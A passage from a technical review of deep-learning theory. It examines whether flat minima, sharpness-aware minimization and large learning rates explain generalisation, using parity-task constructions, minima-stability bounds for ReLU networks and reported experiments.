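where W stands for the last layer's weights, h for the features that enter it, and the sum runs over the squared probabilities of all classes. The final factor is zero when the network is certain and largest when it gives every class the same probability. The term therefore rewards uncertainty directly, in opposition to the cross-entropy loss. Han and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say that their term works effectively only while uncertainty is high. They also prove that, once the features of each class have contracted to a single point, relative flatness falls exponentially as the last layer's weights grow, which is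 the confidence effect again. The recovery is not a clean reversal either, because they added standard regularisation when they removed the term.

Han and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with those of Mason-Williams and colleagues, whose best ResNet-18 in the table had a relative flatness of 4,971 and a test accuracy of 90.8 per cent. Han and colleagues' suppressed network had a value of 2,210, which was an upper bound on the exact quantity. If both teams averaged over images in the same way, the network that generalised well was the sharper of the two. Relative flatness might still be necessary for generalisation within one training recipe, but no single threshold could then separate networks that generalise from those that do not.

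Opazo's own objection is that the upper bound can grow without limit while the predictions and the exact relative flatness stay the same. Adding the same vector to every row of W adds the same amount to every class score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged but can increase ‖W‖² and, with it, the bound. Even a textbook convention that sets one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with writing the same classifier with weights centred on their mean. In ordinary CIFAR-10 training, the excess was only 10 to 12 per cent early on, and weight decay reduced it further. But a term that rewards a higher bound also rewards growth in the shared vector, which has no effect on the predictions.

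To test whether that matters for training, Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifted one network in each pair until its bound was 100 times higher, and trained both for one step with the extra term. Afterwards, the two networks' predictions differed in all 45 pairs. In five fully trained CIFAR-10 ResNets, some predicted probabilities changed by almost the maximum possible amount. With a corrected bound that removes the common component, the predictions in each pair still matched to within rounding error.

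The bound also fails when used to certify robustness. Walter and colleagues (2026) had used it to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot raise the loss by more than a stated amount. But a flat average loss does not guarantee that the loss on any single example is flat, as Opazo's counterexample shows. Three training examples have the same input, 1, but two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradients of the three examples then cancel on average, but none of them is zero, so a small change in the input alters each example's loss in proportion to the change and not to its square. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a class-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the certified limit of 0.000011.

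Opazo reproduced the main effect on CIFAR-10. In five long runs with the extra term, accuracy trailed the ordinary networks by an average of 10.6 percentage points, then rose by 11.9 points after the term was removed and the optimiser settings changed on schedule. But the pattern did not look much like grokking, because three of the networks memorised their training data without falling ten points behind on test images, and the other two fell that far behind without memorising. Opazo concludes that the experiments leave open whether exact relative flatness is necessary. In a further test on five pairs of grokking runs, Opazo kept the bound about 100 times higher in one run of each pair by changing only the component that softmax ignores. The two runs in each pair still began to generalise at the same step.

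## Flattest networks that learn a parity rule and flattest networks that memorise it

Rescaling can make any minimum look sharp, but it can't make a network flatter than the flattest one that fits the data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) therefore asked whether the flattest networks all generalise, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, so the flattest networks are those with the lowest trace among all that fit the training data exactly. In small networks, the answer depended on details of the architecture, such as whether the neurons have a bias term.

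### The task and the trace

Each input is a list of d signs, and the label is the product of the first two. With d = 5, some inputs and labels are:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The label is +1 when the first two signs agree and −1 when they differ. Neither sign alone predicts the label, and the remaining signs are irrelevant. In the main experiments, each input had d = 30 signs, and the networks trained on 100 random examples out of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible inputs.

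The basic network has one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ relu(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The bias bⱼ sets the threshold above which neuron j fires. The loss is the average of (f(x) − y)² over the n training examples. At an exact fit, the trace of the Hessian simplifies to

Tr H = (2/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) holds the derivatives of the output on example i with respect to every weight. The general formula has another term, which multiplies the second derivatives of f by the error, but here the error is zero.

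A neuron adds to ‖∇f(x)‖² only if it fires on x. A firing neuron with activation hⱼ and output weight aⱼ adds hⱼ² through its output weight and aⱼ²(d + 1) through its incoming weights and bias. Without a bias, the second term is aⱼ²d.

### Without a bias, flat networks have small weights

A neuron without a bias fires on x when wⱼ·x is positive, and so it is silent on −x. Whatever its weights, it fires on about half of all random inputs and adds to the trace on each of them. Wen and colleagues show that, once n is of order d log d, this holds for every choice of weights at once. The trace then lies within constant factors of

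Σⱼ (‖wⱼ‖² + d aⱼ²),

which depends only on the size of the weights. Doubling wⱼ and halving aⱼ leaves the function unchanged, so each neuron can balance the two terms, and the sum becomes 2√d Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. A flattest network must therefore keep Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ within a constant factor of the smallest value that fits the data.

That value is small because four neurons are enough for the true rule:

x₁x₂ = ½[relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(−x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(−x₁ + x₂)].

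Here the sum is 4 × ½ × √2, or about 2.8, however large d is. (The proof shifts the weights slightly, because relu has no derivative at zero.) Networks with such a small sum have little capacity to fit random labels. So, with high probability over the training set, every flattest network's expected squared error on new inputs is at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. A wrongly classified input has a squared error of at least 1, so the error rate has the same bound.

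For d = 30 and n = 100 the bound is not very informative, since d/n is already 0.3 before the constants and logarithms. Wen and colleagues trained networks using gradient descent with weight decay, and separately using SAM with a batch size of one, which earlier theory links to a low trace. Both methods reached perfect test accuracy, which is better than the bound guarantees. The trace also fell under weight decay. Weight decay does not target the trace directly, but the link between trace and weight size would suggest this result.

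### With a bias, each example can have its own neuron

A bias lets a neuron fire on a single input. For each training example, take a neuron with

wᵢ = r xᵢ, bᵢ = −r(d − 1), aᵢ = yᵢ/r.

On its own example xᵢ, the neuron has wᵢ·xᵢ = rd, so its activation is rd − r(d − 1) = r and the output is yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one sign, which lowers the product to r(d − 2) or less, so the neuron outputs zero. The network therefore fits all the training examples and outputs zero on every other input. This explicit version comes from *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026). The original proof also covers deeper networks and any training inputs that are corners of the shape they span.

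The memorising network is also among the flattest. On any example, the activations and output weights of the firing neurons must combine to give an output of size 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖∇f(x)‖² is therefore at least 2√(d + 1) for every network that fits the data. For the memorising network, ‖∇f(x)‖² is r² + (d + 1)/r², which equals that minimum when r² = √(d + 1).

Four neurons can implement the true rule with exactly the same trace as the memorising network. Each neuron handles one combination of the first two signs and has weights (±r, ±r, 0, …, 0), a bias of −r and an output weight of ±1/r. Every input activates one neuron at level r, as in the memorising network. For d = 30 and n = 100, with 25 training examples for each combination of signs, the two networks compare as follows at the flattest value of r.

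| | Memorising network | Four-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons in use | 100 | 4 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.22 | about 3 |
| Average-case adaptive sharpness | 1,744 | 8 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | about 485,000 | 68 |
| Error over all possible inputs | 99.99999% | 0% |

The memorising network is right on 100 of the 2³⁰ possible inputs and outputs zero on the other 1,073,741,724. Wen and colleagues count an output of zero as wrong, so the network's error is 1 − 100/2³⁰. Replacing each zero with a coin toss would lower the error to about 50 per cent, which is chance level.

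The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is a worse guide than the trace to which network has learned the rule. At an exact fit, the Hessian has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, and the memorising network divides the lowest possible trace equally among them, so no network that fits can have a smaller largest eigenvalue. The memorising network is therefore flattest by this measure too, and the four-neuron network is about fourteen times sharper. Average-case adaptive sharpness, which accounts for the size of each weight, does favour the true rule, because the memorising neurons need large biases. The construction therefore doesn't settle whether the flattest networks by that measure can memorise.

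The trace does depend on structure, though. A network reaches the lower bound only if, on every training example, the output weights of the firing neurons are proportional to their activations and have the sign of the label. Each neuron must then fire at one fixed level, and only on training examples with the same label. But the condition doesn't restrict how many examples share a neuron, which is the difference between memorising and learning the rule. Liang and Parhi (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, attribute a similar failure in regression to neurons that fire on very few inputs.

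Training can also run into this problem. In the network with biases, SAM reached a much lower trace than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much worse and started to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern with a smooth activation function, with three layers, and with a logistic loss. Since only the baseline had weight decay, the comparison doesn't show how much of the accuracy gap came from seeking flatness and how much from keeping weights small.

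### Normalisation changes the answer again

Wen and colleagues then added simplified forms of two common normalisation layers to the network with biases. All four cases use the parity task.

| Two-layer network | Do all flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias and batch normalisation | Yes, for suitably complete training sets | Yes |
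| Bias and layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The simplified batch normalisation divides each neuron's activation by its root-mean-square over the training set and multiplies the result by a trainable scale γⱼ. The trace is then at least a fixed multiple of Σⱼ |γⱼaⱼ|, and private neurons make this sum large. A neuron that fires on one example in 100 has a normalised activation of 10 there, so |γⱼaⱼ| must be 1/10, and a hundred such neurons give a sum of 10. A neuron that fires on a quarter of the examples has a normalised activation of 2, so |γⱼaⱼ| must be 1/2, and the sum for the four-neuron rule is only 2.

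The theorem for this network also shows that, in any network close enough to the minimum trace, the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs are a negligible part of each neuron's weights. The proof assumes that the training set pairs each arrangement of the irrelevant signs with all four combinations of the relevant ones, and that these arrangements vary enough. Random samples don't satisfy this, but SAM still found such a network from 100 random examples. Across all neurons, the weights on x₁ had length 42.47 and those on x₂ had length 42.48, while the weights on any other input had length at most 5.65. The four largest neurons were almost perfect detectors of the four sign combinations. The largest had weights of 18.58 and −18.58 on the two relevant inputs, and its other 28 weights had a combined length of 0.02. These four neurons account for about half of the squared weight on x₁,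 which means that many smaller neurons also have weight on the relevant inputs.

The most surprising result is that SAM generalised almost perfectly with a simplified form of layer normalisation, because Wen and colleagues had expected it to fail wherever some of the flattest networks generalise badly. This form divides all the activations on an input by their combined length. If only one neuron fires, its normalised activation is 1 whatever its incoming weights, so small changes to those weights don't affect the output. A memorising network and a four-neuron network can both reach the minimum trace of 2. SAM again generalised almost perfectly when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first layer's weights and biases at 10, to stop it from lowering sharpness simply by making those parameters grow.

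Low sharpness can't explain that choice, because the good and bad networks have the same sharpness. Something else in training must favour the good ones. It may be SAM's path through the weights or the starting point, or good flattest networks might be easier to reach. The reported runs with layer normalisation all used SAM, so they don't show whether plain gradient descent would have found the rule too.

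### Weight decay selects and SAM speeds things up

Harwani separated the effects of flatness and weight decay in experiments on grokking, the delayed generalisation that Han and colleagues had studied. Harwani trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113, using weight decay, SAM, both, or neither, with five random seeds. SAM alone made the networks much flatter, but they kept memorising, whereas weight decay alone led them to generalise. Adding SAM to weight decay reduced the number of passes through the data needed to generalise by up to a factor of four. Each SAM step computes two gradients, so the computation fell by at most about a factor of two.

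This is good evidence that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation, but Han and colleagues claimed only that it is necessary. Harwani's report that sharp networks often generalise is more relevant to that claim.

To explain the speed-up, Harwani compares the stability of the memorising network under gradient descent and SAM. Near a minimum, SAM behaves roughly as if each Hessian eigenvalue λ were λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with SAM's radius. A smaller λ is therefore enough to reach the stability limit of 2 divided by the learning rate. For some values of the scale r, gradient descent can stay at the memorising network but SAM cannot.

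This does not fully explain why training ends at the true rule. At the same r, the four-neuron network has the same trace and a larger top eigenvalue, so by this criterion SAM would leave it even sooner. Instability might explain why training leaves a memorising solution, but something else must lead it to the rule. Harwani attributes this to weight decay, which is consistent with the very large difference in squared weights between the two networks.

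### Fewer directions in the representation

If SAM does more than lower sharpness, its other effects should show in what networks learn. Mason-Williams and colleagues had already found SAM networks that were sharper but more accurate, which suggested that SAM has such effects. A third measure, SAM-sharpness, often rose along with the other two.

An earlier clue came from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023), which measured effective rank as the number of principal components needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. SAM lowered this rank in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and in most of the larger ImageNet models tested. In the last block of one vision transformer, it fell from 680 to 617. But in an MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, the rank three-quarters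 of the way through the network rose from 301 to 477.

A small experiment, in which a network with 100 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three, shows how the rank can fall. SAM reduced the effective rank, measured with a stricter threshold of 99.99 per cent, from 19 to 4. At the largest radius, only 10 of the 100 neurons fired on any training example.

To first order, SAM minimises the loss plus its radius ρ times the length of the loss gradient. For a single example with squared error, that length is proportional to the size of the error times ‖∇f(x)‖, and the square of ‖∇f(x)‖ determines the trace at an exact fit. Reducing ‖∇f(x)‖ pushes down the input of every neuron that fires, in proportion to its activation. If the network doesn't need a neuron to fit the data, that neuron's input can drop below zero, which switches it off. The push is strongest early in training, when errors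 are large. The weights were larger at larger ρ, whereas weight decay shrinks them.

But a representation can have high rank even when few neurons fire for each example. In the memorising parity network, exactly one neuron fires for each example, yet the 100 examples produce 100 different directions. The extra pressure from SAM therefore cannot guarantee a simple representation. The mechanism is also less clear in deeper networks, because the vision transformer the team examined lost rank without a drop in the number of active neurons.

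Low rank doesn't explain SAM's gain in test accuracy either. As SAM's radius grew, rank kept falling, while test error first fell and then rose. Andriushchenko and colleagues also forced a low rank by adding a narrow linear layer to networks that match images with captions. One retrieval error fell from 23.3 to 22.7 per cent, and the other rose from 22.2 to 22.9. SAM cut the same two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. On these tasks, lower rank seems to accompany SAM's better accuracy without causing it.

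### More even learning of redundant features

Training images often contain several features that predict the same label, and networks trained with SGD tend to rely on the easiest. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, tested whether networks trained with SAM also learn the harder ones. They used four datasets with two labelled features each. In one, Waterbirds, land birds mostly appear on land backgrounds and water birds on water. After training, they froze the network and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to predict each feature from the network's representations, using balanced data in which the two features were unrelated. A low probe error means the network represents that feature well.

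| Dataset | Test error, SGD | Test error, SAM | Easy-feature probe, SGD | Easy-feature probe, SAM | Hard-feature probe, SGD | Hard-feature probe, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 4.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 5.2% | 4.6% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | 0.5% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

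CIFAR-MNIST is the clearest case, because test error was almost zero with both optimisers but the harder feature was easier to read from the SAM network. On CelebA the hard-feature error fell by 5.8 percentage points, while test error fell by only 0.4. The hard-feature gains on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST are weaker evidence because they are about the size of the variation between the four runs.

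Springer and colleagues traced the effect in a toy network that adds an easy feature, with output weight v_easy, to a hard one, with weight v_hard. SAM first takes a step that increases the loss, and the steepest such step mainly weakens the feature that contributes most to the correct label. Suppose v_easy is 2 and v_hard is 1, the easy and hard features contribute signals of 1 and 0.1 towards the correct label, and SAM's radius is 1. The uphill step moves the weights to about 1.0 and 0.9, so the ratio of v_hard to v_easy rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 before SAM computes the gradient it uses to update the network.

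As a result, examples get more influence if the easy feature already classifies them correctly and the hard feature still doesn't, and the hard feature's weights take relatively larger steps. Imposing either effect without SAM improved the hard feature in the toy network, and imposing both matched SAM's result. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the team could confirm only the change in examples' influence, because ordinary networks don't separate the two features.

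Lower rank is compatible with more even learning, because a network can switch off many redundant neurons and still keep a direction for each of two useful features.

Theory in *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) suggests that the balance between weak and strong features depends on when training stops. The paper studies two-layer linear networks in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. Under SAM with radius ρ, the coefficient on a feature of strength μ grows at a relative rate of 2μ(1 − ρμ/N), where N is larger when the weights are larger. With a radius of 1 and features of strength 1 and 2, the rates are 1.17 for the weak feature and 0.67 for the strong one when N is 2.4. When N is 10, they are 1.8 and 3.2, and the strong feature takes over. If the loss goes to zero and the direction of the coefficients settles, SAM ends at the same solution as gradient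 descent, so comparing only the endpoints would miss the difference. In small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, SAM also gave more weight to faint background pixels, so attention to weaker features isn't always an obvious advantage.

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) derived a similar effect for a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its input. Gradient descent learns the strongest direction in the data first and the weaker ones later, whereas SAM divides the learning time more equally. They then tried to get the same benefit without SAM's extra computation. They used a small model to identify the training examples whose loss fell late, and repeated or augmented those examples when fine-tuning larger language models with Muon and with AdamW, a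 form of Adam with weight decay. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose by up to 18 per cent relative to the baseline. Because those runs changed the data and not the optimiser, they are stronger evidence for the value of learning the harder examples sooner than for any particular account of SAM.

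## How a large learning rate limits the bends in a learned function

On the parity task, networks with the same trace could either memorise or learn the rule, so width alone was a poor guide to what a network had learned. Width is more informative for a network with a single input and one hidden layer. In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) proved that if the largest eigenvalue of such a network's Hessian is small at a minimum, the learned function cannot bend much where the training data are dense. Sharpness here means this eigenvalue, unless another measure is named. Gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, so a large learning rate rules out functions that bend strongly where the data are dense.

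### From the largest eigenvalue to the bends

The network is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ relu(wᵢx + bᵢ) + c,

where x is a single number. Neuron i outputs zero on one side of its threshold tᵢ = −bᵢ/wᵢ and follows a straight line on the other. The whole function therefore consists of straight pieces that meet at the thresholds, and at tᵢ its slope changes by |aᵢwᵢ|, ignoring the sign.

With half the mean squared error as the loss, the Hessian at an exact fit is the average of ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ over the n training examples. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the average of (∇f(xⱼ)·v)² for any vector v of length 1. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so choosing v along the mean gradient gives

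λ_max ≥ ‖(1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)‖².

The mean gradient is easy to write out. Its entry for the output bias c is 1, because raising c raises every output equally. Suppose neuron i fires on a fraction p of the training points, and these points have mean position m and mean distance D from the threshold. Ignoring signs, the neuron's entries are p|wᵢ|D for its output weight, p|aᵢm| for its input weight and p|aᵢ| for its bias. Their squares add up to

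p² [wᵢ²D² + aᵢ²(1 + m²)] ≥ 2|aᵢwᵢ| · p²D√(1 + m²),

because the sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the numbers squared. Write g(tᵢ) for the factor p²D√(1 + m²). A neuron can fire either to the left or to the right of its threshold, and g takes whichever side gives the smaller value. Adding up all the neurons gives λ_max ≥ 1 + 2 Σᵢ |aᵢwᵢ| g(tᵢ), and the stability limit λ_max ≤ 2/η then gives the theorem:

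Σ |change of slope at t| · g(t) ≤ 1/η − 1/2, summed over all the bends.

The bound depends only on the function the network computes. Rescaling a neuron's weights leaves |aᵢwᵢ| unchanged, so it can raise the sharpness far above this lower bound but can't bring it below. Layer size doesn't appear in the bound, so it holds for any number of spare neurons. It also applies to SGD, whose average step is the same as gradient descent's. Deep linear networks have no such property, since their minima can compute different functions and still be equally sharp.

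The proof requires a Hessian, which doesn't exist if a bend falls exactly on a training point, and the bends of very smooth solutions tend to fall there. Mulayoff and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem, which adds a correction to the right-hand side. The correction is small when the network has few neurons beyond those it needs for its bends.

### A curve through seven points

The factor g depends only on the inputs. The table shows its values on the right-hand side for training inputs at −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 (the left mirrors them). At a learning rate of 0.4, the weighted sum of bends can be at most 1/0.4 − 0.5 = 2, and the last column shows the largest single bend this limit allows.

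| Position of the bend | Training points beyond it | g | Largest change of slope at η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.62 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.22 | 9.1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.032 | 62 |
| beyond 3 | 0 | 0 | no limit |

A bend between the last two points counts about a nineteenth as much as one near the centre, mainly because g contains the square of the fraction of points on which the neuron fires. Bends outside the range of the data don't count at all.

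Suppose six of the labels are 0 and one is 5. If the 5 is at x = 3, one neuron can fit the data. The curve stays at zero until x = 2.5 and then climbs with slope 10, so its weighted change in slope is only 0.32. With the best scaling of that neuron's weights, the largest eigenvalue is 4.7, just under the limit of 2/0.4 = 5, so gradient descent can stay at this solution.

If the odd label is at x = 0, the curve must rise by 5 between −1 and 0 and fall by 5 between 0 and 1. Its slope must therefore change by at least 10 between −1 and 1, where g is never below 0.41. The weighted sum is then at least 4.1, and the largest eigenvalue is at least 9.2. No network of this kind can remain at that fit when trained with a learning rate of 0.4, however many neurons it has, unless a bend falls exactly on a training point. The learning rate would have to be below about 0.22 for the fit to be stable.

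Training experiments show the predicted smoothing. Mulayoff and colleagues ran gradient descent nearly to a minimum and then tripled the learning rate. The loss jumped, and training ended at another minimum, where the function was smoother. When they trained from one starting point with several learning rates η, the final sharpness matched 2/η each time, and the function became smoother as η grew. At the largest rate, the function was flat in the middle of the data but still bent noticeably beyond the outermost points. A tutorial by Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, shows a similar effect with 1,000 neurons and 30 noisy points. The function had fewer and fewer straight pieces as the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.5.

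### Noisy labels with one input

The theorem so far assumes that the network fits every label exactly. With noisy labels an exact fit is usually undesirable, and Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed the assumption. An imperfect fit brings back the part of the Hessian that vanishes when the errors are zero, but they showed that this part cannot offset the rest by more than an amount that depends on the training loss L. For inputs between −x_max and x_max, with x_max at least 1, the weighted sum of bends is at most

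1/η − 1/2 + x_max √(2L).

Suppose n equally spaced inputs have purely random labels of typical size σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so a curve through all the labels needs slopes of order σn and has to change direction at a fixed share of the n points. Its weighted sum of bends is therefore of order σn². Gradient descent cannot settle on an exact fit unless its learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller, so doubling the number of examples cuts the largest usable rate to about a quarter. Every exact fit in this setting is a very sharp minimum, which would help explain why networks take longer to fit noisy labels than clean ones.

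Qiao and colleagues use the limit on bending to derive a limit on overfitting. The generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data, shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. This holds for every solution that satisfies the stability limit and has bounded outputs, but only on an interval inside the range of the data where g stays above some constant. For evenly distributed inputs, the middle two thirds of the range is such an interval.

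A function with a small gap can still have a large error, as a straight line does when the true function is curved. An error bound also requires that the network fit the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does, and that the true function satisfy a similar limit on bending. The squared error then falls as n^(−4/5), close to the best rate that any method can achieve for functions of this kind. Kernel methods, which combine a fixed set of features, can do no better than n^(−3/4) in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.0001 requires 10⁵ examples at the first rate and about 2.2 × 10⁵ at the second.

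If the learning rate is too large, training may diverge, or the functions it can still reach may be too straight to match the true function. In the experiments, error first fell and then rose as the learning rate increased, as it usually does when a regulariser is strengthened. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches a solution that fits well enough for their error bound to apply, although the networks they trained did so over a wide range of learning rates.

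Liang and Parhi measured error over the whole range of inputs, including the ends, where the limit on bending is very weak. For functions that the limit allows, no method can guarantee an error over this whole range that falls faster than n^(−1/2). Reaching an error of 0.0001 therefore takes at least 10⁸ examples, compared with 10⁵ for the interior alone.

### Logistic loss lets a network escape the limit

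Classifiers usually train on logistic loss or cross-entropy, and the limit on bending can fail for them. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, took n equally spaced inputs with arbitrary labels of +1 and −1. They constructed a network that outputs +γ or −γ at each input to match its label. Its largest eigenvalue is at most of order

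(n²γ + 1) e^(−γ).

The factor n² reflects the bends, as with squared error. But the whole expression is also multiplied by the curvature of logistic loss at a confident prediction, which is about e^(−γ). For 100 examples, with constants dropped, the expression is 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20. A network can therefore fit random labels and still be arbitrarily flat if it is confident enough. This is an extreme form of the confidence effect that makes image classifiers look flat. Rescaling alone could not make a memorising network this flat.

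A weaker version of the smoothness result survives. Qiao and Wang call a training point uncertain if the network's output there lies between −γ and γ, for a chosen threshold γ. A stable network must be smooth between its leftmost and rightmost uncertain points, though the guarantee weakens exponentially as γ grows. To extend this to new data, they must assume that the network already approaches the true probabilities as n grows, however slowly. Stability then improves the rate to about n^(−2/5) in the region where the true probabilities are uncertain. Because the assumption excludes the problematic solutions, the theorem explains how well a reasonable classifier does but not why training finds one.

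In the experiments, gradient descent did find reasonable solutions. With 80 to 400 noisy examples and constant learning rates, it did not converge to the flat solutions that memorise the data, especially when there were many examples. The limit on sharpness would have allowed those solutions, so something about the path from the starting weights must have kept gradient descent away from them.

### Many inputs leave room at the edge

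Much of the one-dimensional result still holds for networks with several inputs trained on squared error. A neuron's threshold is then a plane, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the function bends along it. Nacson, Mulayoff and Ongie (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, replaced the second derivative with the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in all directions, and obtained a similar weighted limit. They also found that, at any fixed learning rate, there is a function that stable networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate well, although a stable network with two hidden layers can compute it. Without the stability requirement, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so the restriction comes from the learning rate.

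Liang and Parhi worked out what the limit means for new data when the inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a fold at distance t from the centre, g is proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9 this factor is 10⁻⁵ in three dimensions and 10⁻¹² in ten, so the limit barely restricts folds near the surface. Most of the data lie near the surface when d is large. The shell beyond t = 0.9 contains 27 per cent of the ball's volume in three dimensions and 65 per cent in ten.

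They proved that the generalisation gap still goes to zero as n grows, at a rate of at least n^(−1/(2d+2)). They also proved a lower bound of order n^(−2/(d+1)) on both the gap and the squared error. The lower bound can be illustrated by slicing small caps off the ball with planes that lie 0.01 inside the surface, which makes each cap about 0.1 wide. Each cap gets a neuron that is zero outside the cap and rises to 1 at its top, and the neuron's output has a plus or minus sign. Ignoring constants, the number of caps that fit on the ball without overlapping is as follows.

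| | 3 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of caps | 100 | 10⁹ |
| Share of the ball in each cap | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Weighted sum of all the folds | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Squared error if the signs are guessed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Examples needed for about one per cap | 10⁴ | 10¹¹ |

Every combination of signs gives a different function, and each has a weighted sum far below any realistic limit. Only an example inside a cap reveals that cap's sign. Getting the error below 0.01 therefore takes about 10⁴ examples in three dimensions and 10¹¹ in ten.

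By comparison, the gap for networks with small weights, which weight decay favours, shrinks at about n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions, which gives 0.01 at 10⁸ examples. The effect of a neuron in a small cap on the mean gradient, and so on g, falls with the square of the fraction of points on which it fires, whereas weight decay penalises its weights in full even if it fires on a single example.

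The lower bound is a worst case. Stability cannot guarantee a better result when the true function may be any function within the limit, but gradient descent might still avoid the bad solutions when the true function is simple. The upper bound is also far from the lower one. In three dimensions, it guarantees a gap of 0.01 only at 10¹⁶ examples. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training has this problem.

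### Neural shattering

Liang and Parhi trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 512 examples with ten inputs. The true function was linear, and they added noise of variance 1 to the labels. They trained one network with a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay. The largest eigenvalue of its loss Hessian hovered around 2/0.9, or about 2.2, so it was at the edge of stability. Its mean squared error against the true function at the training inputs was 1.105. A network that reproduced the noise exactly would have an error of about 1, so this one had essentially memorised its labels. They trained the other network with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, and its error was 0.055.

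The neurons in the first network looked much like those in the cap construction. Each fired on at most 10 per cent of the examples, yet many had large weights. In the second network, all the neurons stayed active and the weights remained small. Liang and Parhi call the first pattern neural shattering, because the neurons' thresholds cut the dataset into small pieces that the network can fit separately. Training can satisfy the limit on sharpness by making neurons fire less often instead of shrinking their weights.

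The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the large learning rate caused the shattering. An experiment with five inputs is better evidence. It varied the learning rate and adjusted the number of passes to keep total training constant. As the learning rate rose, a growing share of neurons fired on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the neurons that still fired grew. In one set of runs with five inputs, the large learning rate gave worse results than a small one, the reverse of the pattern with one input.

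More data also helped less as the number of inputs grew. With five inputs and no weight decay, the error fell roughly as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of examples, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many examples. With weight decay, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5), so four times as many would be enough to halve it.

Rarely active neurons can also be useful if the unusual examples they fit have correct labels. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, studied which examples benefit from a large learning rate. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks, using squared error. When a run reached the edge of stability, they continued it in two copies, one at the same learning rate and one at half that rate, which moved the second copy away from the edge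 for a time. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the class boundary, typical images with the wrong label, and correctly labelled images that they had shifted far from the rest.

For the same amount of training (learning rate times steps), the copy at the edge of stability learned the shifted images and the wrong labels faster, and the typical and boundary images more slowly. When the team shifted the unusual images by the same distance but in random directions, most of the effect disappeared, so the advantage came mostly from the shifts sharing a direction. In a separate small model, neurons that rarely fired but had large weights appeared when the data contained a group of examples with a shared shift, and they fitted that group selectively. With cross-entropy, only the wrongly labelled images kept the advantage, because the gradients of the others faded once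 the network was confident about them. A large learning rate can therefore speed up the learning of both rare but genuine patterns and labelling errors.

### The arrangement of the data decides how much smoothness helps

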